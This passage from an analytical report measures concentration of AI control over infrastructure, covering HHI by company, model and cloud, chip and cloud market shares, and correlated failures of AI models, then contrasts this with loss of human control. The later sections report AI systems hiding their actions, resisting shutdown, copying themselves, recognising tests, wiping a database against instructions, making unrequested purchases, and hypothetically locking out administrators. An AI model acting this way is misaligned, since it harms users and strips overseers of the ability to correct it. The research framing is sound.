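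The websites in the study used 45 certificate authorities, and seven of those accounted for 98% of sites. Slovakia and Czechia are among the least centralized countries for hosting and DNS, but they are the two most centralized for certificates. An average across layers would make both countries look unremarkable.

The study identifies only the company that handles the last step in delivering a website. If a clinic puts Cloudflare in front of its booking site, the study counts Cloudflare as the host, even if the patient database is on another company's server. Cloudflare could block visitors to the site, but that doesn't mean it could delete the database.

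Habib and colleagues also measure dependence between countries. Insularity is the fraction of a country's popular websites that use a provider based in that country. For hosting, it is 92.1% in the United States, 64.8% in Iran, and 3% on average in Africa. A concentration score can miss dependence on another country. Turkmenistan has the second-lowest hosting concentration score in the study, but only 4% of its popular sites use local providers and 33% use Russian ones. The HHI is low when sites are spread across many Russian companies, even though a decision by the Russian government could affect all those companies at once.

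A related measure, the endemicity ratio, shows whether a provider is global or regional. It is 1 minus the ratio of the provider's average share across countries to its highest share in any country. A provider with 10% of the websites in every country scores 0, and one that operates in only one of the 150 countries scores 0.99. Regional providers are easy to overlook in worldwide totals. For example, SuperHosting.BG is tiny globally but serves 22% of the popular websites in Bulgaria.

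When the team repeated the hosting measurements in May 2025, the overall pattern had barely changed. The largest increase was in Brazil, where the score rose from 0.145 to 0.235 as Cloudflare's share grew from 36% to 46%. The difference between the squares of those two shares accounts for about nine tenths of the increase. Russia had the largest decrease, from 0.055 to 0.050.

Many AI agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to software and data. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, measured how concentrated the hosting of these tools is. Sohail tried to connect to 179 public tool servers in June 2025 and reached 76. Cloudflare's network hosted 65 of those 76, for an HHI of 0.736, or about 7,360 points.

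This figure probably exaggerates the concentration, because 56 of the 76 servers came from the directory of a single hosting platform, Smithery, and shared one web domain. If Cloudflare carries all 56, the other 20 servers have an HHI of about 2,750. That is still high by the American standard, but the sample is small and includes no private company servers.

### The same servers at four levels

Suppose that AI agents now make all the technical decisions for the country's booking servers. Five companies operate the agents, and each company's agents make 20% of the decisions. The HHI by company is 5 × 20² = 2,000.

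Three of the companies use the same AI model, and the other two each use a different one. By model, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, so the HHI is 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. All the agents run on two clouds, one with 80% of the decisions and the other with 20%, so the HHI by cloud is 6,800. If each company runs 200 equally busy copies of its agent, counting every copy as a separate controller gives an HHI of 10.

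| What counts as one controller | Shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 1,000 copies with 0.1% each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Operating company | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 | 5 |
| AI model | 60, 20, 20 | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| Cloud host | 80, 20 | 6,800 | 1.5 |

The servers are the same in every row, and the merger rule accounts for the differences. Three companies with 20% each form three pairs, and treating the companies as one holder adds 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points per pair, which raises the total from 2,000 to 4,400.

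Concentration measured from real data can vary just as much. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, studied who holds the token of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on its rules. Researchers have to choose which holders to count and whether to treat several addresses belonging to one organisation as one holder or many. Depending on which defensible choices were made, the HHI ranged from 109 (very low) to 2,336 (highly concentrated), while the Gini coefficient changed by less than 0.003. Liu and colleagues recommend publishing a range along with the choices behind it.

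Counting ultimate owners can lower measured concentration as well as raise it. Matter and Widmer (2026), in *Who Owns the Online Media?*, measured the audience shares of online news in ten countries. In Poland the HHI was 0.26 when they counted each website separately and 0.16 when they counted ultimate owners. Many outlets have dozens of ultimate owners, and dividing an outlet's audience among them lowers the index.

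A pension fund that owns a few percent of a newspaper probably has little influence on its front page, and Matter and Widmer offer some evidence on this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in the events that two outlets covered averaged 0.42 if they had the same immediate owner and 0.04 if they didn't. The link with shared ultimate owners was much weaker. The immediate owner therefore looks like the more informative unit for news coverage. Researchers could test units for AI agents in a similar way, by checking which agents change their behaviour together when a company or host changes something or when a model is changed.

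### Which unit to use

Different parties can determine different things about the same server, so it makes sense to choose the unit separately for each type of decision.

Counting operating companies is often a sensible place to start, because the company sets its agents' goals and permissions and can cancel their accounts. This count suits questions such as who could cut off small clinics or change the booking rules. But it doesn't show that a flawed update to one model could affect three of the five companies on the same night.

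Counting models would show this, but it can mislead in other ways. Two companies may give the same model opposite instructions, or let one copy delete databases and the other only read logs. Different models may behave alike, so counting them separately can understate the concentration. A developer's power over a model also depends on who runs it. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can change the model for everyone who uses it there, but it can't alter a copy that a clinic has downloaded.

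It isn't obvious what counts as one model. People often adapt existing models, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* notes that researchers must choose whether to credit the adapted version or the original. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports the HHI both by developer and by individual model, which at least lets readers see how much the result depends on this choice.

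Counting each running copy separately is useful when each has its own access and memory, because an attacker who takes over one copy may be able to change only the servers it manages. For most other purposes, the number of copies is too arbitrary. If a company splits the same work among twice as many copies, the company's contribution to the HHI halves, even though the same people could still stop all the copies with one command.

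The choice of what the shares measure can matter as much as the unit. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' AI models. Measured in dollars instead of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), the market is consolidating, and concentration among model developers has risen by 72%. Neither dollars nor tokens measure control, because an agent can write thousands of words of harmless reports and then delete a database with one short command.

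Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, had to use an even less direct quantity, each company's share of the business relationships they extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. The HHI was 0.054 for computing and hardware and 0.036 for AI models, far below the American thresholds. But a contract for a million chips counts the same as a small pilot project, and Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration.

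For the booking servers, it would be best to publish all four rows of the table, with a note on what each party can do. Averaging them into one figure would be a mistake, because an average of 2,000, 4,400 and 6,800 doesn't describe any party's control over the servers.

### Concentration and the AI share of control

In the worked example AI systems made every decision. Suppose instead that they settle a fraction a of all decisions, and people settle the rest. An AI system that has a share s of the AI decisions then has a share a × s of all decisions. Squaring this gives a² × s², so adding up the AI systems gives:

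AI part of the overall HHI = a² × HHI among AI systems

The HHI among the AI systems was 4,400 by model. If AI settles a tenth of all decisions, its part of the overall HHI is 0.1² × 4,400 = 44. If AI settles nine tenths, its part is 0.9² × 4,400 = 3,564. The difference comes entirely from the AI share of control, since the concentration among AI systems is the same in both cases.

The full index also includes the people:

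Overall HHI = a² × HHI among AI systems + (1 − a)² × HHI among people

If thousands of clinics each employ their own administrator, the second part is close to zero, and the overall HHI rises from about 44 to about 3,564 as AI goes from making a tenth of the decisions to making nine tenths. But if a single company's engineers make all the human decisions, the same change cuts the overall HHI by more than half, from 8,144 (8,100 + 44) to 3,664 (100 + 3,564).

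The overall HHI and the AI share therefore can't replace each other. An HHI of about 3,600 could come from three models that make 90% of decisions, or from one model that makes 60%, with thousands of administrators making the rest. Anyone reporting on AI control should publish the AI share and the HHI among AI systems separately. Conventional software can have its own term in the formula.

Each member of the five-member committee that votes on a clinic chain's database has a fifth of the votes. The HHI by seat is therefore 2,000 when all five are human, and it is still 2,000 after AI systems have replaced all of them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, because each replacement may not look alarming on its own. An HHI by seat doesn't reflect that composition. An HHI by model could reflect the change,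 but only if several of the AI members ran on the same model.

The formula also requires each controller to belong to only one group. Suppose one company's engineers settle half of all decisions and its AI agent settles the other half. Counting them separately gives an HHI of 5,000, and counting them as one company gives 10,000. The higher figure is more accurate if the engineers could overrule the agent in time. If they only approve whatever it proposes, their half probably belongs in the AI share.

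### What shares leave out

Shares count every unit equally. In the study by Habib and colleagues, a hospital's website counts the same as a page of football scores if both are among the country's top 10,000. Weights can correct for this. If one of the five companies runs the emergency hospitals, and each of its decisions counts as much as four ordinary ones, its share rises from 20% to 50% and the HHI from 2,000 to 3,125. But the analyst has to choose the weight, and there is no neutral way to decide that an emergency department matters four times as much as a dentist.

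They also leave out the power to change the rules. Liu and colleagues found that transfers of Uniswap's token were spread widely across addresses, with a weekly HHI of only 386. But just two addresses together had enough votes to reach the quorum for changing the exchange's rules, and only five of the fifty largest senders held enough of the token to propose a change. In the clinic example, a company could process hardly any bookings and still hold the administrator rights that determine how every booking works.

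An HHI for one layer also ignores dependence on the layers beneath it. The five companies in the example rely on two clouds between them, and both clouds may buy their chips from the same manufacturer. Google has the most relationships in the data that Cen and colleagues collected. When they ranked companies by how far upstream they are in the supply chain, the chip manufacturer TSMC came first and Google dropped out of the top six. Their search started from 36 AI model developers, so companies that rarely deal with those developers are probably under-represented.

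A provider's share doesn't show whether its users could switch to another. A host that serves 80% of clinics has less hold over them if each keeps a tested backup with another company, while a host that serves 5% may have complete control over clinics that can't move their records. Backups may be rare even for services that matter to a whole country. AquaLab's *Consolidation in Internet Infrastructure*, a project at Northwestern University, found that the median government web domain has one DNS provider.

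## Shared suppliers and shared models

Nobody has published figures on which AI models make what share of the decisions about digital infrastructure. Much more evidence exists on who makes the chips, who owns the computers, who rents them out and whose models people use. This evidence shows which companies could interrupt or change AI services for many users at once, but it doesn't measure how far AI controls a particular system, such as a booking server.

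### Chips and computing capacity

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The OECD cites a 2025 estimate that the American company Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. That share alone implies an HHI of at least 6,400. This market excludes the specialised chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is lower.

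Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips, and manufacturing is even more concentrated. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC had over 60% of the world market for contract chip manufacturing, and about 90% for the most advanced chips. Its management said that year that 99% of the world's AI chips used TSMC technologies. The South Korean company SK Hynix reportedly has more than half of the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Many of these figures are rough because they come from press reports or the companies themselves.

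So a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's probably still depends on TSMC. But a stoppage at TSMC would affect clinics slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers, with capacity converted into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

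Although five companies have a combined share of 71%, the HHI is probably moderate by American standards. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points. An unequal split among the four would raise this somewhat.

The ownership figures rely on analysts' estimates, company accounts and capital spending, because chip makers rarely disclose exact sales. They leave out chips smuggled into China and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. They use each chip's maximum rated speed, which can differ from its speed in practice. Epoch AI gave the five companies' share as about two-thirds in a newsletter, so a difference of a few percentage points between two dates may not reflect a real change.

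The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million). Both rented nearly all of this from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, these two companies and the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and xAI together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

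### Cloud services

Published cloud shares differ mainly because they cover different markets. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 63% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. *Big techs' AI empire*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, puts the same three companies at nearly 75%, but only of the market for basic rented computing and storage, the part that matters most for AI. In the UK, Microsoft and Amazon alone take up to 70% of customer spending, according to July 2025 findings by the competition authority, reported in City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*.

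Synergy put the three largest providers' market shares at 29%, 20% and 13%, with Google third. Since no other provider was larger than Google, the HHI must have been between about 1,400 and 1,900. It was probably near the bottom of that range because many smaller companies share the rest of the market.

CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy's data, gives the three companies a combined 67% for that quarter, though the definition of the market may have changed. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's third-quarter share was three points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's three points lower. This shift leaves the two companies' combined share the same but slightly lowers the HHI. Anthropic and SpaceX also entered the world's top ten cloud providers for the first time, so some AI developers are now cloud providers too.

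The cloud and model layers are also linked by investment. The OECD notes that Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and that Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its main training partner. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a loop in which a company with a large cloud business can build better models, the models attract users, and the users' data help improve the next models. They warn that reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure, meaning parts whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. A cloud failure would affect the clinics much faster than a chip shortage would, because a booking site stops working when its server does.

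### Model use and downloadable models

Data on model use are weaker. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), citing researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech, reports that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Users can't download closed models, so they depend on a service that the developer or its partners run. Brookings doesn't specify which users or which market these percentages cover. Several companies' models make up the 80%, so squaring it wouldn't give an HHI.

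Downloadable (open-weight) models give users more choice than these shares suggest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models. A model four months behind is probably good enough for routine server maintenance. A clinic that has downloaded one can also keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms.

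The clinic still needs computers to run the model, and it may rent them from one of the same three clouds. If a thousand clinics download the same model, they also share its flaws, and some might run a faulty version for years because the developer can't correct their copies.

### How one fault reaches many users

Monoculture means that many separate users rely on the same AI model, or on models that behave alike. In the booking server example, an update that makes the most popular model misread a common firewall setting could lock patients out at three of the five companies on the same night.

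Other faults spread in the same way. An attacker who finds text that tricks one copy of the model can try it on the others. A supplier's changes can also disrupt many applications without any malfunction. According to Brookings, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the access points for the GPT-3.5 models they depended on.

Monoculture doesn't necessarily increase the average number of failures. Suppose there are 1,000 servers that book medical appointments, and every model has a 1% chance each week of a fault that stops all the servers it runs. On average, ten servers fail per week, however many models there are. If each server runs on a separate model, these failures are spread over time and patients can book somewhere else, but if one model runs every server, all 1,000 stop together about once every two years.

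If p is the chance of a fault and the models fail independently, the spread of outcomes depends directly on the HHI (on the scale from 0 to 1):

Variance of the share of servers that fail = p(1 − p) × HHI

Concentration is therefore most harmful where damage grows faster than the number of failures. For example, neighbouring clinics might be able to take the patients of ten closed clinics, but not of a thousand.

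The formula no longer holds if different models tend to fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in an agent's behaviour into three parts: one shared with other agents from the same model family, one shared with every agent in the same circumstances, and one specific to that agent. Using models from several families reduces only the first of the two shared parts. If every clinic's agent reads the same mistaken security bulletin, five different models may all make the same bad change.

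### Measuring whether models fail together

Researchers usually study whether models make the same mistakes by giving many models the same multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models this way in 2025. According to Ross and colleagues' summary, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models might agree more often than that, as students who have never met make the same mistakes in exams.

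To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to decide how much agreement to expect. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this choice can reverse the conclusion. The simplest baseline uses only each model's accuracy. If two independent models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then:

Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models count as agreeing on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, two models that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of questions and both be wrong on 4%.

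Now suppose that 60 of 100 questions are easy and both models always get them right. The other 40 are hard, and each model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. Both models are still 80% accurate, but they now agree on 80 questions and are both wrong on 10. That is far more shared errors than the simple baseline predicts, but no more than expected under a baseline that includes the difficulty of each question.

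Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to 72 models that had answered 14,042 questions, and to 451 models, most of them downloadable, that had answered 11,994 harder questions. The excess agreement shrank substantially in both sets of models, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

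This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated. The similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models, which got some of the hard-looking questions right. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models share the same blind spots. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

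They advise researchers to justify their baseline from theory, include a diverse set of models, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. They found some monoculture in the larger collection, because the models grouped by developer rather than by which subjects they were good at. They couldn't determine whether the smaller collection had any.

A clinic that uses one model to check another's work has a simpler concern, which is how often both are wrong at once. In the worked example this happens on 10 questions out of 100, and the clinic bears that risk whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If the tasks are just hard, a third model of similar ability may not help much, and a person should review those cases. If the two models share a flaw from their training, a model trained differently might catch the errors.

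### Trading agents that behave alike

Exam questions also can't show what happens when many models act on the same system. Ross and colleagues studied this by having AI agents trade a single asset in simulated financial markets, where the experimenters knew the asset's true value.

In the first experiment by Ross and colleagues, seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between the price and the true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, they used a regression to remove the part of its trades explained by the price gap, since this part pushes the price towards the true value. They then measured how strongly the remaining parts correlated within each of the 21 pairs of models.

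The correlation was higher for pairs with better scores on general ability tests. Ability and having the same maker together explained 47% of the variation between pairs on one test and 58% on another, but having the same maker had no statistically significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies behave more alike than two weaker models from the same company, so buying from more companies may not give much protection.

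The evidence about companies is thin. The study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include just three pairs from the same company. With so few, the study could easily miss a real effect. The 21 pairs also aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them, so the result for ability is probably less certain than it looks. Most of the models were small and cheap rather than their companies' best.

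The remaining behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake either. If two models react sensibly to a price trend, their reactions count towards the correlation, because the regression removed only the effect of the price gap. Adding trends and analysts' views to the baseline might lower the correlation, as adding question difficulty did for exams.

If the correlation does represent shared error, there is a limit to how much adding models can help. For N models whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

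Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Seven models would cut the variance to 0.003 if they were independent, but with that correlation they cut it only to about 0.012, and no number of models could bring it below 0.010.

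Next they ran markets for 100 rounds, during which the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As they replaced more random traders with copies of one AI model, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously. Agents that behave alike can therefore improve a system when their shared information is good.

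The result reversed when every agent received the same misinformation. In each round the agents read eight comments, all claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap grew to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models had done so every time with neutral comments.

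Each of these markets contained copies of only one model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of models from several companies would have resisted the misinformation better. The misinformation was also unusually uniform, whereas real traders would see some people disagree with it. Ross and colleagues caution that other fields may not behave like their simulated market. Still, a false security bulletin that reached every clinic's agent would create a similar situation.

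### From HHI to expected loss

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) derives a direct link between the HHI and expected loss for farms that each follow fertilizer advice from one AI model. Each farm's error has a part shared by all users of the same model and a part specific to the farm. The shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the model's average squared error, r.

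Every farm bears a cost from its own error. There is also a social cost, with weight λ, that depends on the square of the average error across all farms, as when too much fertilizer pollutes shared water. For n farms:

Expected loss = (r/2) × [1 + λ(ρ × HHI + (1 − ρ)/n)]

The last term is negligible when there are many farms, because the errors specific to each farm cancel out. Errors shared within a model don't cancel, so loss rises linearly with the HHI. With Belgaid's illustrative values of ρ = 0.25 and λ = 20, the bracket equals 2 for five models with equal shares, 3.2 for three models with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, and 6 for a single model.

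This result holds only if all the models are equally accurate and their shared errors are uncorrelated across models. If one model is more accurate, moving farms to another increases their error. With many farms, moving the first few from a model with error r₁ to one with a larger error r₂ reduces the total loss only if λ is greater than (r₂ − r₁)/(2ρr₁). If the second model has 50% more error and ρ = 0.25, λ must exceed 1.

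Correlation between the models matters even more. If they are equally accurate and the shared errors of every pair have the same correlation κ, Belgaid's general formula amounts to replacing the HHI with:

Effective HHI = HHI + κ(1 − HHI)

| Models and shares | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Three models (60%, 20%, 20%) | 4,400 | 7,200 | 9,720 |
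| Five equal models | 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,600 |
| 1,000 equal models | 10 | 5,005 | 9,500 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models provide no more protection than two independent ones. An HHI computed only from market shares could therefore be almost zero while most of the risk remained. Nobody has measured κ for agents that run infrastructure.

Belgaid applied the model to five cereal crops in Morocco, using published accuracy figures for nine types of prediction model. Spreading farms across three models, while allowing average error to rise by at most 10%, reduced the calculated loss by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop. With κ at 0.5, the reduction was 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 it almost disappeared. Belgaid assumed the values of ρ, λ and κ rather than measuring them, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate real savings.

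The assumption that errors in opposite directions cancel fits infrastructure worst. One farm's excess fertilizer can offset another's shortage in the regional total, but one clinic's working server doesn't make up for another clinic's lost database.

### The case against the monoculture worry

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and, with Jon Kleinberg, developed an influential 2021 model of how monoculture can do harm. The 2026 paper is mostly about hiring, where critics fear that if employers share one algorithm, an applicant it rejects will be rejected everywhere.

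Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the number of algorithms. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates using the same algorithm, someone who comes second at the first firm can still be the top remaining candidate at the next. Ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though monoculture may change which ten.

This reply doesn't apply to booking servers, because the number of working servers isn't fixed. If a faulty update stops 600 of them, another 600 don't start up to replace them.

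Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that independent algorithms bring more information to a decision. In the 2021 model, each of two firms can do best by adopting a shared algorithm more accurate than its own, yet together they hire worse candidates than if both had kept their own. But such models assume independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible for people as well as algorithms. When errors are already highly correlated, this objection to monoculture is weaker because sharing an algorithm removes little diversity.

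A monoculture could also use an ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that a shared score averaged from all the firms' estimates produced the best hires. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. They accept that building an ensemble may cost too much in practice. For the clinics, several models could vote on each risky change, which might catch one model's mistakes, but the software that counts the votes would be a new single point of failure.

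The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that agents may stop exploring alternatives. Suppose all the clinics' agents learn from one shared record, and a good hosting company has two bad weeks. Every agent may then avoid the company, so nobody finds out that it is better than the alternatives. If the agents learn in separate groups, some groups will probably have had better luck with the company and will keep using it. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, Hedden and Raghavan found that more separate groups meant fewer failures to identify the better option.

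One advantage of monoculture is that a single algorithm is easier to inspect for discrimination than several interacting ones. By the same reasoning, a single model is easier to test for security flaws. A developer that runs a shared model can also correct a flaw for all its users at once.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can gain by using its own algorithm to find good candidates whom the shared one overlooks. The incentive is weaker for infrastructure. A company that runs clinic servers on a less popular and slightly worse model bears all the consequences of the extra errors, while much of the benefit goes to patients and hospitals elsewhere, who are less likely to face a nationwide outage. Ross and colleagues describe the same collective action problem among firms that deploy AI. Each firm has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if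 everyone would be safer if firms used a wider variety of models.

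## How concentration differs from loss of human control

If a faulty model update stops 600 booking servers overnight, the developer can withdraw the update in the morning. Concentration made the failure large, but somebody could still correct it. If AI agents instead keep the servers locked and no administrator's password works, people have lost control, whether of one server or all 600.

Concentration describes how few parties hold control, while loss of human control describes whether anyone can still correct the AI systems. The two are confused partly because "control" can refer to two things. An agent controls a server if it determines what the server does, and people control the agent if they can direct or stop it. Both can be true at once, as when a clinic's agent runs the server without asking for approval but the manager can cancel its account at any time.

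### Definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of a review by 96 experts, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This definition is demanding enough to exclude a case where a clinic can't stop its agent but the developer can, because somebody still has control. It also excludes a case where an agent ignores every command for an hour before an engineer unplugs the server, because there was a clear path to regaining control throughout.

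Bengio and colleagues changed the second condition in the 2026 edition. In the section on loss of control, regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an AI system has spread through a hospital's network, and the staff can remove it only by replacing every computer. They know how to regain control, but doing so would be extremely expensive, so the case fits the 2026 wording better than the 2025 wording. The 2026 glossary keeps the older wording, so Bengio and colleagues may not have meant to change the meaning.

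Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, an AI system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or by making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do this, or the behavior may be unintended. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, even though the systems don't resist oversight. This happens because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or because people trust the systems and nobody requires a check. Most research concerns the active, unintended form, and Bengio notes that researchers have studied the passive form particularly little. In the 2026 edition, the passive form appears only in a footnote and a glossary entry.

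The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, has a looser definition. It covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't mention whether they could regain that ability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that a literal reading would cover mishaps that already happen. In one of their examples, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after its user told it not to change anything. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

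Stix and colleagues think that the Code's authors probably didn't mean to include such cases. They propose grading events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gives three degrees:

- A deviation causes limited harm and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
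- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Only bounded and strict events count as loss of control in this scheme. To find out where researchers draw the line in practice, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic cost. Eight were bounded, and the four strict ones all involved human extinction. None would cost less than about $1.4 billion, so Stix and colleagues placed the boundary between deviation and loss of control there. The figure is the inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government set in 2011 for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

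Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both, and all the scenarios fall on a single line in their two-axis graph. This weakness matters for any comparison with concentration, because concentration can make an event more severe without making it more persistent. A $5 billion outage that ends within hours would score far higher on both axes than an AI system that nobody can ever remove from one small clinic's server. Stix and colleagues accept that cost is an imperfect measure and that severity and persistence can differ.

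In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They leave out passive loss of control and focus on power-seeking systems, which gather resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal.

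Their review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to such a loss, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a model to copy itself. Three authors rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold in real deployments. No study did well on the last of these. They conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a judgement about the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

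The review is also out of date on capabilities, because the newest models it covers are from mid-2025. It rates situational awareness (a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances) as "weakly implausible". Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models regularly recognised when they were being tested, which is one form of this ability. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the situational awareness rating depends more than any other on how strictly they score the studies.

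These differences can confuse even specialists. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as having low persistence, but Stix and colleagues describe it as difficult to contain. Anyone who reports that an AI system is "out of control" therefore needs to specify who lost control and what regaining it would require.

### Where the safety reports place the two conditions

In the 2025 edition, Bengio lists loss of control among malfunctions, together with unreliability and bias. Market concentration is in a different section, on systemic risks, together with labour market disruption and environmental harm. The concern is that a few companies will dominate decisions about how to develop and deploy AI, and that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in finance, healthcare and cyber security at the same time. This could happen without any AI system escaping anyone's control,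 and Bengio gives market concentration as one way AI could have catastrophic consequences without loss of control.

The 2026 edition has no section on market concentration and no glossary entry for it. The only systemic risks it covers are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition also covered, but don't mention concentration. In a foreword, however, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists "concentration of power" among the challenges that the report reviews.

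This doesn't show that experts now consider concentration unimportant or part of loss of control. The 2026 edition also refers readers to its section on human autonomy for scenarios similar to passive loss of control, which places them among the systemic risks, where market concentration used to be. That seems reasonable, since passive loss of control comes from how society uses AI and doesn't require any system to malfunction.

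### Four combinations

An HHI depends only on shares. If one company runs every booking server in the country, the HHI is 10,000 whether its engineers can stop the AI agents in a minute or haven't had a working password for a year. A test of one company's off-switch also doesn't show how many other companies there are. High or low concentration can therefore occur with or without human control, which gives four possible combinations.

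| | People can correct the systems | People can't correct them, at least for a time |
|---|---|---|
| **High concentration** | The Amazon and Cloudflare outages of late 2025 | Hypothetical: one AI system runs a country's critical servers and has locked out the administrators |
| **Low concentration** | Hypothetical: a thousand clinics each run their own agent and can switch it off | Unintended actions by Claude on real websites, reported in October 2026 (a partial and temporary case) |

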